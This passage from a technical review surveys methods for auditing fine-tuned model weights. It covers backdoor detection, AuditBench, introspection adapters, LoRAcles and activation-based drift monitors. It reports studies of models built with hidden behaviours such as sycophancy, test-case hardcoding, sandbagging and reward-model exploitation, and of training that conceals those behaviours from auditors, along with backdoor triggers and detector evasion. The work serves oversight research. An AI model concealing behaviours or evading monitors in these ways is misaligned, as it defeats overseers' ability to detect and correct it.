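| One short text | 28 emotions | 20,000 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The metanetworks that used the raw factors often performed close to chance. When Han, Neri and colleagues removed the canonical form from W2T, its results on the celebrity adapters also fell close to chance. The canonical form therefore accounts for most of W2T's improvement over the raw factors, although GLNet does almost as well as W2T on the celebrity adapters without using the canonical form.

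The result for emotions is the most relevant to language models but also the weakest. However, one short text gives a model very little to learn from, and an ordinary fine-tuning set would probably leave a clearer trace in its weights.

W2T did much better at predicting accuracy. On 10,000 adapters trained on the same set of science questions, its average error was 0.32 percentage points and its rank correlation with the true accuracy was 0.95. The adapters differed in learning rate, number of epochs and dropout, so its predictions may partly rely on traces of these settings in the weights. Han, Neri and colleagues did not compare W2T with a predictor that received the settings directly. Unterthiner and colleagues did make that comparison for their small networks, and the settings alone predicted accuracy with an R² of 0.92 to 0.94, though the weights added information.

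A W2T model trained on celebrity adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 worked almost as well on adapters for version 1.5, with an AUC of 0.89. The two versions are closely related, so this result doesn't show that W2T would work across model families. The adapters in all these tests changed only the query and value matrices, and none of the labels concerned harmful behaviour.

### Learning from models without labels

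Public hubs hold over a million models, but many have little documentation. An autoencoder can still learn from them because it needs no labels. Its encoder compresses a model's weights into a shorter list of numbers, and its decoder approximately reconstructs the weights from that list. A small predictor can then learn to predict a property from these lists, using only the models for which that property is known.

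SANE, an autoencoder from 2024, cuts each layer's weights into pieces of fixed length and processes them as a sequence. It learns to reconstruct the weights and to give similar representations to altered copies of the same model, including copies with reordered units. In *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025), Falk, Schürholt and colleagues adapted SANE to 2,000 vision models from Hugging Face, with 171 billion weights in total. The original method normalised its reconstruction error layer by layer, which requires all the models to have the same architecture. Falk and colleagues normalised it over each batch of pieces instead, so one autoencoder could learn from very different models.

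The experiments mainly tested whether the decoder could generate new networks. When the autoencoder was trained on the full collection, the ResNet-18 networks it generated for CIFAR-10 were 40.7% accurate without further training. Accuracy was 10.7% when it was trained only on the 360 ResNets in the hub sample, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The full collection contained about 20 times as much data, so the gain may come from the amount of data as much as its variety.

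The networks generated for ImageNet, a much harder image dataset, performed near chance until Falk and colleagues fine-tuned them. An autoencoder can reproduce weights closely and still lose small details that behaviour depends on, so a monitor that uses one could miss a harmful update that changes the weights only slightly. SANE also predicted accuracy poorly when Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested it on their own ResNet-18 networks, with a τ of 0.63 compared with 0.84 for simple layer statistics. They attribute this mainly to using a training set about a fifth the size of SANE's original one.

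In *WeightCLIP*, Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues (2026) try to make a model's compressed representation reflect its training data more directly. They train a second encoder on samples from each dataset, and pull the model's representation towards that of its own dataset and away from those of other datasets. Without this, they argue, information about the data competes with noise, training settings and equivalent orderings of the weights. They designed the method for finding and generating models. It might also help an auditor check whether a developer trained a model on the kind of data the developer declared, but someone would need to test it on false declarations.

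### Larger and more varied zoos

A metanetwork's score means little if the models in its zoo barely differ. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues point out that an earlier ResNet-18 zoo varied only the random seed, so predicting a property of its finished models mostly meant predicting random variation between seeds. In another collection, which Unterthiner and colleagues examined, the gap between training and test accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points among networks that differed only in seed and about 3 points among all networks (variances of about 0.00001 and 0.001). A developer would rarely care about a difference of 0.3 points.

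Training several networks with the same settings but different seeds can also make a test too easy. If one of them is in the training set and another is in the test set, the metanetwork can identify the settings and output the answer it learned for the first network. Unterthiner and colleagues avoided this by training only one network per combination of settings.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues built new, more varied zoos. They put all the checkpoints from each run in the same data split, so a metanetwork could not be trained on an early checkpoint and tested on a later one from the same run.

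| Zoo | Models | Weights per model | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1,600 | 11.2 million | Learning rate, weight decay, seed |
| Vision transformer, fixed size | 728 | 21.7 million | Pretrained starting model, optimiser and other fine-tuning settings |
| Vision transformer, varying size | 1,015 | 2.0–85.9 million | Architecture, pretrained starting model, fine-tuning settings |
| Backdoored ResNet-18 | 600 | 11.2 million | Type of attack, share of poisoned images, target class, training settings |

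Ordinary graph metanetworks are hard to run on models this large because they process every weight at every step. A second step on the 21.7-million-weight transformer did not fit in the processor's 64 gigabytes of memory. The hierarchical metanetwork takes one step at full detail and then merges the units of each attention head or layer into a single node. This shrinks the transformer's graph from 46,951 nodes and 19.8 million connections to 88 nodes and 123 connections, so further steps need almost no extra memory or computation.

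The next table uses Kendall's τ to show how well each method ranked unseen models by accuracy. The last column gives the best result among the hierarchical versions tested, which makes that method look slightly better than it should.

| Test | Layer statistics | Ordinary graph metanetwork | Hierarchical metanetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, all training examples | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-18, 10% of training examples | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
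| Vision transformer, fixed size | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Vision transformer, unseen architectures | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

A τ of 0.94 means about 97% of pairs were in the right order. The hierarchical design helps most when labelled models are scarce or large, as they usually are for a developer. The unseen architectures were all within the size range used for training, so the last row doesn't test whether a metanetwork trained on small models can assess bigger ones.

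Predictors based on simple layer statistics remain a strong alternative to complex metanetworks. They beat the ordinary graph metanetwork on both transformer zoos and nearly matched the best method (0.86 against 0.87) at predicting how well ResNet-18 networks cope with blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images. Evaluations of complex metanetworks should therefore include them as a baseline.

### Detecting backdoored twins

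The backdoored zoo comes closest to what a monitor needs. Each backdoored network has a clean twin with the same architecture, settings and seed, so a metanetwork can't succeed by recognising the training recipe. The attacker adds a trigger to between 5% and 50% of the training images and relabels them all as one target class. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three attacks and obtained these AUCs:

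| Attack | Trigger | Layer statistics | Ordinary graph metanetwork | Hierarchical metanetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | White patch in a corner | 0.986 | 0.977 | 1.000 |
| Blended | Faint version of the patch | 0.999 | 0.454 | 0.999 |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the whole image | 0.997 | 0.553 | 1.000 |

The hierarchical version in this table uses a graph transformer, a more powerful kind of network, after merging the units. A version without the transformer reached only 0.896 on BadNets. The detector based on layer statistics missed about 22% of the BadNets models despite its high AUC.

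The near-perfect scores may partly reflect label imbalance caused by the poisoning. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so relabelling a random 5% of images as the target class raises that class from 10% of the labels to 14.5%, and relabelling half raises it to 55%. The clean twins were trained on balanced labels, so a detector could do well by detecting the imbalance, perhaps in the biases of the last layer, without finding any trace of the trigger. This would also explain why simple statistics work so well. Adding clean networks trained on equally unbalanced labels would test this explanation.

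No test required a detector to recognise a type of attack missing from its training set. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues warn that attackers could use a published detector to design backdoors that evade it, and that a clean result does not guarantee a safe model.

A developer that updates one model repeatedly would need a different kind of zoo. Its base model and training recipe stay largely fixed while the data changes, so the zoo should contain pairs of harmless and harmful updates made from that base model with that recipe. Building one for a model like Composer would be extremely expensive, since the later version has about 12,000 times as many weights as the largest transformer in these zoos. The W2T experiments show that training thousands of LoRA adapters on a smaller model is affordable, but the developer would still have to show that a detector trained on those adapters works on full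 updates of the larger model.

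## Describing in words what a weight change taught the model

A metanetwork can predict only the properties labeled in its training data, such as whether a model has a backdoor. A developer who doesn't suspect a specific problem would rather ask what changed and get an answer in words. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2025) defines this as a task called WeightDiffQA, in which a system receives a model M, a fine-tuned version M′ and a question about how they differ, and must answer correctly in plain language. The task suits an auditor who can't see the fine-tuning data or has too much of it to read. Answers are also easy to grade, because researchers can choose the correct answer first and then fine-tune a model to make it true.

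Some methods give the weight difference to a separate language model and never run M′. Others run M′, usually after modifying it so that it describes itself. A platform that doesn't want to run a suspicious file can use only the first kind.

### Training a model to describe its own update

Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), the method that Goel and colleagues propose, runs the changed model. It trains a single LoRA adapter, A, to work with any fine-tuned version of M:

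1. Choose a question and an answer, such as "What topic have you been trained on?" and "Harry Potter".
2. Have a language model write examples that fit the answer, and fine-tune a copy of M on them.
3. Repeat this for thousands of different answers.
4. Add A to each copy in turn, ask the question, and adjust only A to make the correct answer more likely.

For n copies M₁ to Mₙ, with questions q and answers y, the loss is

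L(A) = −(1/n) × [ln P(y₁ | q₁, M₁ + A) + … + ln P(yₙ | qₙ, Mₙ + A)]

A two-token answer adds 1.39 to the sum if the model gives each token a probability of 0.5, and 0.21 if it gives each token 0.9. Because A is the same for every copy but the answers differ, A can make the loss small only by making each copy's output depend on how that copy differs from the others.

For their main test, Goel and colleagues created 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each with its own hidden topic. One adapter made the model bring up the NBA only if the user's message began with the trigger "Your SEP code is 432". The researchers trained A on 4,660 of these adapters and tested it on the other 100. A language model graded each guessed topic from 1 to 5. The table gives the average grades for Qwen3-4B. In the "20 questions" method, another language model guesses the topic from the answers to 20 ordinary questions asked without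 the trigger.

| Trigger in the test adapters | Direct question | 20 questions | DIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit code, as in training | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Invisible character at the start | 1.19 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Invisible character anywhere | 1.23 | 2.31 | 4.58 |

DIT did about as well as an auditor who knew the secret code and included it in all 20 questions. Although A was trained only on rank-1 adapters, it also worked on adapters of higher rank. It worked well on full fine-tunes of Gemma3-4B and less well on those of Qwen3-4B.

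It could not find the triggers. Goel and colleagues trained another version to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, and that version got none of the 100 right in any of five models. They compare the problem to a program that prints "yes" only if its input has a particular hash. A reader can see that the program might print "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so is very hard.

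DIT also did not generalize to another kind of fine-tune. Goel and colleagues made 8,860 more adapters, each trained on 100 invented news stories that expanded on one headline, and trained a second version of A to report the headline. This version scored 4.22 on held-out news adapters for Qwen3-4B but only 1.22 on the hidden topics. The version trained on topics scored 1.25 on the news adapters. Asking the models directly scored 1.00 to 1.21, so each version had learned to answer one question about one kind of update.

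### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to overcome this with a larger model and more varied training. They made 682 fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in eight categories, and trained their main adapter on versions from six of those categories. One version downplays fire safety risks, another introduces errors only when a user asks it to fix spelling, and another always chooses the cheapest home. They removed explicit mentions of the behaviour from many of the training examples, so that the adapter could not succeed by repeating phrases the model had learned.

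Shenoy and colleagues also added a second training stage to reduce invented answers. The adapter answered questions about models it had not trained on, and a language model graded each answer from 1 to 10. They then used DPO to make answers graded 7 or higher more likely than answers graded at least two points lower.

Model size mattered most. With the adapter, the share of correct descriptions of held-out behaviours rose from 37.7% in the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% in the one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. Training on more categories helped mainly with behaviours similar to those in training. In the 14-billion-weight model, increasing the number of categories from one to seven raised the share from 20.5% to 64.4%. On an outside benchmark, training on five categories raised it from 1.9% to 10.0%, and training on seven didn't raise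 it further.

A rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models already hold the information in a form close to words, and that the adapter mostly brings it out. That would explain why one adapter can work on models that learned their behaviour in very different ways.

### AuditBench

The outside benchmark was *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models built for comparing auditing methods. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, some quietly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases.

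Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of concealing it. Half the models learned from transcripts of 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents that describe a model with the behaviour. To conceal the behaviour, the researchers pressed the models to admit what they had learned and had a language model rewrite the admissions to reveal nothing. One method then trained models to imitate the rewritten answers. The other, KTO, also penalised the original admissions, and it produced models that were harder to audit.

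An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions each model and makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any guess is right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The most helpful added tool was scaffolded text completion, in which a helper model writes many passages of raw text for the audited model to continue. This raised the success rate to 58.0% overall and to 83–87% on the models trained with documents. On models trained with transcripts and KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

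In Shenoy and colleagues' comparison, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs with an introspection adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for scaffolded text completion, which requires no special training. The adapter's answers included a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, so the agent often received a correct description but did not choose it.

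Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on harder cases. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher while behaving normally otherwise. A language model condensed the adapter's answers for each one into five guesses, and one of the five was right 57.8% of the time. The guesses identified the willingness to comply but never mentioned the cipher. Another model had learned to exploit 52 biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training. Its answers to 100 questions revealed 16 of these biases with the adapter and only two without it. The answers never mentioned the aim of getting higher scores.

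The third case involved two models that deliberately do badly on tests, a behaviour that ten earlier methods had failed to detect reliably. The adapter described such behaviour in 33.0% of its answers about these models, but also in 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models that don't have it. If one model in ten behaved this way, only about 19% of such descriptions would be correct. An auditor would have to ask many questions about a model and compare how often the answers described this behaviour with how often they did for other models.

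Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter has a high false positive rate, tending to report a behaviour it learned to report even when the model has none of them. This is probably partly because its training set apparently included no such models. The adapter is also weaker at describing behaviour that the base model already had when the adapter's training began. It described two such behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when later fine-tuning introduced them. Developers who update the same model repeatedly would therefore do better to train the adapter on an early version they trust.

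### Keeping only the largest direction

Rank truncation needs no training. It takes the SVD of each matrix in ΔW, keeps only the piece with the largest singular value, and adds that piece to the base model. The auditor then asks the resulting model about its unusual habits.

The method relies on how AuditBench's models were trained. Each ΔW is the sum of two adapters, one that teaches the behaviour and one that conceals it. Suppose the first is the diagonal update (4, 0) and the second is (0, 3). Their sum is (4, 3), and truncating it to its largest component leaves (4, 0), the behaviour without the concealment. If the concealment were (0, 5) instead, truncation would keep the concealment and discard the behaviour.

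In an experiment on all 56 adapters, GPT-5 read the truncated models' answers to 15 prompts and made ten guesses about each model. It succeeded 85–98% of the time on models trained with documents but only 18–38% of the time on those trained with transcripts, about the same as with ordinary chat.

One likely reason for the gap is that truncation can at best undo the concealment. Before the concealment training, models trained with documents admitted their behaviour 59% of the time, and those trained with transcripts only 10.5%. The documents describe the behaviour in words that the model can repeat, whereas the transcripts only demonstrate it. The shape of the updates may also matter. One direction dominated most matrices in the document-trained adapters (their stable rank was close to 1). The transcript-trained adapters were less concentrated, so behaviour and concealment may have shared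 directions. However, the experiment did not show that the largest direction holds the behaviour.

A model usually learns more than one thing from a real update. For the model with 52 learned biases, whose matrices have a higher stable rank, truncating the matrices to rank 1 revealed none of the biases, and truncating them to rank 2 or 3 revealed three.

### Reading the weights without running the model

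*LoRAcles* (2026), by De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues, presents language models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them, without running the changed model. De Schamphelaere and colleagues train each adapter on a few documents from ordinary pre-training data, then train the LoRAcle to answer questions about those documents from the adapter's weights. In one training example, the question is what the model learned to know or do, and the answer describes advice on managing asthma. Because any documents will do, the researchers didn't have to invent behaviours to label and could use up to 100,000 adapters.

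*LoRAcle*, the documentation for a version built on Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion weights, gives the procedure:

1. Take the SVD of ΔW for seven kinds of matrix in each of the 48 layers. The result depends only on the product BA, as in the canonical form that Han and colleagues use for W2T.
2. Keep the 16 largest directions of each. For matrices that read from the residual stream these are input directions, and for matrices that write to it they are output directions. This gives 16 × 7 × 48 = 5,376 directions.
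3. Put 5,376 placeholder tokens in the LoRAcle's prompt, followed by the question.
4. At an early layer, add one direction to each placeholder's activation h, using h′ = h + ‖h‖v, where v has length 1.

If a placeholder's activation is (3, 4), which has length 5, and its direction is (1, 0), the new activation is (8, 4). The LoRAcle starts from the same base model as the adapter it reads, so a direction that represents asthma in one model should mean something similar in the other. Directions from a different base model would be meaningless to it. Every direction is added at the same strength relative to the activation, so doubling ΔW would leave the LoRAcle's input unchanged. An operator would need the Frobenius norm to measure the size of an update.

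De Schamphelaere and colleagues report the best results so far on AuditBench. In *blessed_run_2*, ceselder (2026) reports that an April 2026 checkpoint based on Qwen3-14B gave at least one right answer out of six for 78.6% of the AuditBench models, and that 56.0% of all its answers were right. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because ceselder chose the checkpoint partly for its scores on these tests.

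| Method | Runs the changed model? | Counts as a success if | Success on AuditBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Yes | One of ten guesses is right | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Yes | One of ten guesses is right | 58.0% |
| Introspection adapter | Yes, with the adapter added | One of ten guesses is right | 59% |
| Rank truncation | Yes, in truncated form | One of ten guesses is right | 85–98% (documents), 18–38% (transcripts) |
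| LoRAcle checkpoint | No | One of six answers is right | 78.6% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the experiments used different investigators and the LoRAcle read adapters for a smaller model. Even so, reading the weights appears competitive with questioning the model.

LoRAcles can sometimes find triggers too. The same checkpoint named the trigger in at least one of four answers for 12 of 20 backdoors (60%), though only 30% of its answers were right. DIT failed on triggers made of random digits, while De Schamphelaere and colleagues claim success only for triggers with a meaning, such as a request on a certain subject. A meaningful trigger probably leaves directions in the weights that correspond to words, which a random code may not do. The success rate also fell from 60% to 35% after five more rounds of training.

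Training on more adapters improves accuracy slowly. In the experiment documented in *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, increasing the number of adapters from 2,500 to 25,000 raised the share of correct answers on AuditBench from 4.8% to 9.8%. The checkpoint that reached 56.0% was also trained with reinforcement learning, with a language model grading its answers, so the training method seems to matter as much as the amount of data.

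A LoRAcle's accuracy also depends on how many directions it receives. In *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, a LoRAcle that received one direction per matrix gave at least one right answer for 8.9% of AuditBench models. This rose to 35.7% with 16 directions and 42.9% with 48, then fell to 32.1% with 64. Rank-1 truncation can succeed with only one direction because the truncated model still has the whole base model to turn that direction into behaviour, while a LoRAcle has to infer the behaviour from the direction itself.

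De Schamphelaere and colleagues warn that LoRAcles often give made-up answers and describe only the most salient change. The Qwen3-Coder version usually gets the subject right but may attach a fact to the wrong person or organisation. The bias towards salient changes is the more serious problem for a developer. If a small part of the data in a broad coding update also taught the model to cheat on tests, a LoRAcle could accurately answer that the model got better at coding without mentioning the cheating.

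All these methods need a base model to subtract. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about a network's raw weights without a base model. The networks used for training had ten kinds of deliberate but harmless oddity, such as an exaggerated response to one token, and no backdoors. The language model still detected backdoors with an AUC of 0.93 for a standard attack and 0.81 across four attacks, including two designed to leave little trace. In the four-attack comparison, the best hand-designed statistic did slightly better than the language model on the standard attack but fell to 0.45 on one of the two low-trace attacks. The language model scored between 0.74 and 0.89 on all four.

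These networks had only about 2,000 weights, and feeding in every weight of a large model would take far too much computation. At a threshold that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, the oracle also flagged 20% of clean networks. Its answers also came from a fixed vocabulary, so it is closer to a metanetwork that takes questions as input than to a system that describes a model in open-ended text.

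### Recovering a whole document

A short description can be correct and still leave out most of what a model learned. *From LoRA to Language* (Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test, which is to reconstruct a skill document from the LoRA adapter it was compiled into. Skill documents are instructions for a kind of task, such as reviewing code, and run from a few hundred to a few thousand words. Developers increasingly compile them into adapters to keep prompts short, but an adapter can't be read or edited like a document.

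The researchers listed the key instructions in each of 37 documents and counted how many the recovered version contained. As a control, they repeated each test with the adapter for a different skill. They also measured how much of the recovered text had no support in the original document.

| Method | Runs the adapter? | Instructions recovered | With the wrong adapter | Unsupported text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
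| Copy the most similar known document | No | 26.9% | – | 66% |
| Writer with a learned encoding of the weights | No | 20.9–22.7% | 22.5–23.1% | 55% |
| Writer with words and instructions matched to the weights | No | 22.3% | 1.6% | 54% |
| Executing Writer | Yes | 38.7–43.7% | 1.3–1.5% | 39% |

The Executing Writer works much like DIT. It adds a small trained adapter to the adapted model, which then writes the document itself. The writer with a learned encoding recovered over a fifth of the instructions, but it did just as well when given the wrong adapter. This control showed that it had learned to write plausible skill documents without using the weights.

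The researchers also measured how much more probable the correct document is with the right adapter than with a wrong one. For the learned encoding, the difference was 0.001 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), or about 1.4 bits for a 1,000-token document. Identifying one of the 11,000 training skills would take 13.4 bits. For the Executing Writer, the difference was about 3.6 nats per token, or over 5,000 bits for a document of the same length.

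Reading weights can still work. The LoRAcle for Qwen3-Coder had a difference of 0.87 nats per token on 181 held-out adapters, compared with 0.001 for the skill encoder. The texts and base models differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large, and both readers trained on a similar number of adapters. One possible reason for the gap is that the skill adapters were unusually alike, with an average cosine of 0.88 between different skills, which left little for the encoder to distinguish. Another is that a LoRAcle receives the weights as directions its base model already uses, while the skill encoder had to learn how to translate them.

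The Executing Writer did best on adapters trained to recite their document. For 41 skills it had not seen, it recovered 90–93% of the prose instructions from these adapters at rank 64. It recovered 1–2% from adapters trained only on examples of the desired behaviour, which is how most adapters are trained. Those adapters did contain some of the information, since attaching them to the base model gave about half the improvement that the original document gave. But the Executing Writer had trained only on adapters whose training involved the text of the document.

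For the behavioural adapters, Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues used an agent that runs the base and adapted models on the same tasks and writes a skill document from the differences it finds. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the base model won 25% of games and the adapted model 81%. The agent's document raised the base model to 58%. However, an agent given the adapter for an unrelated task wrote a document that raised it to 52%, so most of the gain did not depend on what the household adapter had learned. General knowledge of chores was not enough to produce the gain either, since an agent that saw the task description and a score but no gameplay wrote documents that lowered the base model's success to 11%.

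The result was different when nobody could have guessed the behaviour. One adapter had learned arbitrary conventions for a software configuration file. Documents based on this adapter led to exactly correct files 21% of the time, while documents based on the wrong adapter never did. Two other adapters had learned a pointless extra step in the household game. The agent stated the right step in 10 of 12 sessions, while agents that saw only demonstrations or the base model never did.

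### Checking an answer

The wrong-adapter control takes little enough compute for routine use. A developer can ask the same question about several unrelated updates and discard any answer that comes up for all of them. Harmless updates made with the usual training recipe are the most useful controls, because they also show how often the method produces false reports of harmful behaviour.

An answer that passes this check is worth testing against the model's behaviour. For example, if the LoRAcle's answer is that an update taught a model to introduce spelling errors, the developer can give the base and updated models the same hundred texts to correct and count the spelling errors in each model's output. Clearly more errors from the updated model would confirm the answer, even if the explanation of how the method found it is wrong. A result of no difference is harder to interpret, because the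 answer may be made up or the behaviour may need a trigger that the hundred texts don't contain.

A model's confirmation of its own description is much weaker evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues steered the AuditBench models towards honesty while the agent questioned them. The steered models often reported faults they did not have. The agent pursued those false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

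Weights can also help narrow down which prompts to test. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, look for the hidden subject of an image adapter by searching for prompts that point along the main input directions of its update. This search generates no images. They then run only the shortlisted prompts through both the base model and the adapted one, and keep those for which the adapted model's images are consistent with one another and clearly different from the base model's. A similar search over text prompts could give an auditor of language models a shortlist to test, but it could find a rare trigger only if that trigger were among the candidates.

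Checking that a description is complete is much harder than checking that it is accurate, because testing the listed behaviours doesn't reveal the missing ones. The developer can at least estimate how many behaviours the method misses by teaching a test model several at once, some common in the training data and some rare, and counting how many the method reports.

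## How weight monitors compare with tests, activation monitors and production metrics

After updating a model, a developer can inspect its weights, test it, read its activations, check the training loss, or watch how the released version does with real users. Each method needs different access and can miss different problems.

| Method | What it needs | Cost of each check | What it can show | What it can miss |
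|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural evaluation | A running model, test prompts and a judge | Generating and judging every answer | Harmful behaviour itself | Behaviour that no test prompt brings out |
| Activation monitor | A running model, access to its internals, and usually examples of the trait | One pass over each prompt, with no answer to generate | Internal changes along chosen directions | Traits that nobody chose |
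| Production metrics | Real users and logs | Little computation, but users meet the faults first | Changes in requests, outputs and visible failures | Harm that users don't notice |
| Training loss | The training log | None | How well the model fits its training examples | Whether those examples teach something harmful |
| Weight monitor | The weights before and after, and usually reference updates | Arithmetic on stored files | How far and in what direction training moved the model | Everything outside the weights |

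### Production metrics

Production metrics come from the logs of a running service. They track changes in what users send (input drift), changes in what the model returns, such as longer answers or more refusals (output drift), and how often visible failures occur, such as code that doesn't run (error rates).

One common measure of drift, the population stability index, sorts requests into categories and adds up this product for each one:

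(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose Python requests fall from 70% to 50% of a coding tool's traffic, and all other requests rise from 30% to 50%. Python contributes −0.2 × ln(0.5/0.7) = 0.067 and the rest contribute 0.2 × ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.102, so the index is 0.17. It would be 0 if the shares stayed the same. This calculation doesn't involve the model, so input drift is evidence about the users. To find out whether an update changed the outputs, a developer has to serve the old and new versions to similar users at the same time.

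Real traffic provides much larger samples than most tests. Distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026). A busy service can collect that many quickly, but someone still has to judge them, and users will already have received the bad ones.

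Error rates also miss harm that looks like success, such as working code with a security flaw. When a developer trains on users' reactions, as Cursor does with Composer, the training directly optimizes for better reactions, so an improvement in them is weak evidence that the model has no other problems.

Customers who can use a model only through its provider cannot compare its weights, so they depend on production metrics and their own tests. The provider may change the model without changing its name. Kaplan describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

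### Seven directions in the activations

The most direct comparison of these methods is in the 2026 study by Nghiem and colleagues, who measured several signals on the same fine-tuning checkpoints and compared them with the models' behaviour. Their own monitor follows seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. It works in six steps:

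1. For each trait, write five system prompts that demand it and five that demand the opposite. For harmlessness, one prompt tells the model to refuse harmful requests, and another tells it to ignore safety and ethics.
2. Combine each system prompt with the same 30 questions, such as "Is it ever okay to lie?". Record the base model's activation at the last token of the input, just before it would start to answer. This gives 150 activations for the trait and 150 for its opposite.
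3. Subtract the average of the second group from the average of the first and scale the result to length 1. This is the trait's direction, d.
4. At every checkpoint, run 115 prompts that don't mention the traits, and average the activations at the last token.
5. Measure how far this average has moved along each direction since the start of training, and divide by the length of the starting average.
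6. Feed the seven results to a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It predicts the share of misaligned answers, and a prediction above 6% raises an alarm.

If h₀ is the average activation at the start and h is the average at the checkpoint, the fifth step calculates

drift along d = (h − h₀) · d / ‖h₀‖

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and their average moved from h₀ = (3, 4) to h = (2, 6). The change is (−1, 2), and h₀ has length 5. If the direction for harmlessness were (1, 0) and the one for power-seeking were (0, 1), harmlessness would have drifted by −1/5 = −0.2 and power-seeking by 2/5 = 0.4.

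To choose the layer for these measurements, Nghiem and colleagues added each direction to the activations at several layers and looked for a layer where this changed the model's answers strongly without making them incoherent.

Each checkpoint's label came from its answers to 72 open-ended questions, which GPT-4o scored from 0 to 100 for alignment. Answers scoring below 30 counted as misaligned, and a checkpoint with more than 6% misaligned answers was labeled dangerous. If all 72 answers were usable, the threshold fell between four and five misaligned answers, so labels near it are uncertain.

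### Results on 468 checkpoints

Nghiem and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They calibrated a monitor for each model on four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture with some harmful requests, and ordinary mathematics. They then tested the monitors on three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with negative associations. The test covered 36 training runs with 13 checkpoints each. Of these 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous.

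| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False positives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| LoRA norm of each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Length of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
| Total LoRA norm | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

The seven directions missed 4 dangerous checkpoints, while the total norm missed 109. Training loss did about as badly, which is unsurprising because the loss falls when a model learns its examples, whether harmful or harmless.

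Of the alternatives, the persona vector comes closest to weight monitors in sensitivity. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to track character traits in a model's activations. Each one is a single direction, calculated by taking the model's average activations while it writes answers that show a trait and subtracting the average while it writes answers that don't. Nghiem and colleagues built one for "evil" from pairs of evil and helpful answers. It caught nearly all the dangerous checkpoints but also flagged 64 of the 251 safe ones, so one direction was not enough to separate harmful drift from ordinary drift.

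The success of the seven trait directions depends heavily on the random forest. With ridge regression, a linear method, they missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints with 21.1% false positives. The norms of the separate layers did slightly better overall with ridge regression, as the table shows, but missed 32.7% with a random forest, so the random forest helped only the trait directions. Gradient boosting on the trait directions missed 2.3% but raised the false positive rate to 11.6%. The low miss rate is therefore more reliable than the low false positive rate.

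The activation monitor's performance also depended on which traits it tracked. It missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, and 43.9% when it used seven random directions. The layer norms missed fewer than either, so reading activations was not an advantage in itself.

### Why this is a test of the simplest weight signals

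Nghiem and colleagues gave their weight monitors only norms, which ignore an update's direction, while their activation monitor had seven directions chosen for the task. The comparison shows that relevant directions work better than norms, but not that activations hold more information than weights. A fairer comparison would give the weight monitor seven contrastive weight vectors of the kind Fierro and Roger make, one for each trait.

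Bao and colleagues come closer to such a test with TRACE, their method for comparing a full update with reference updates. They train one set of reference models to comply with harmful requests, one to refuse them, and one on ordinary tasks, then average the updates in each set. The average for refusal and the average for ordinary tasks are combined equally into one harmless reference. The method then looks for the mixture closest to the new update:

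ΔW ≈ a × (harmful reference) + b × (harmless reference), with a and b at least 0

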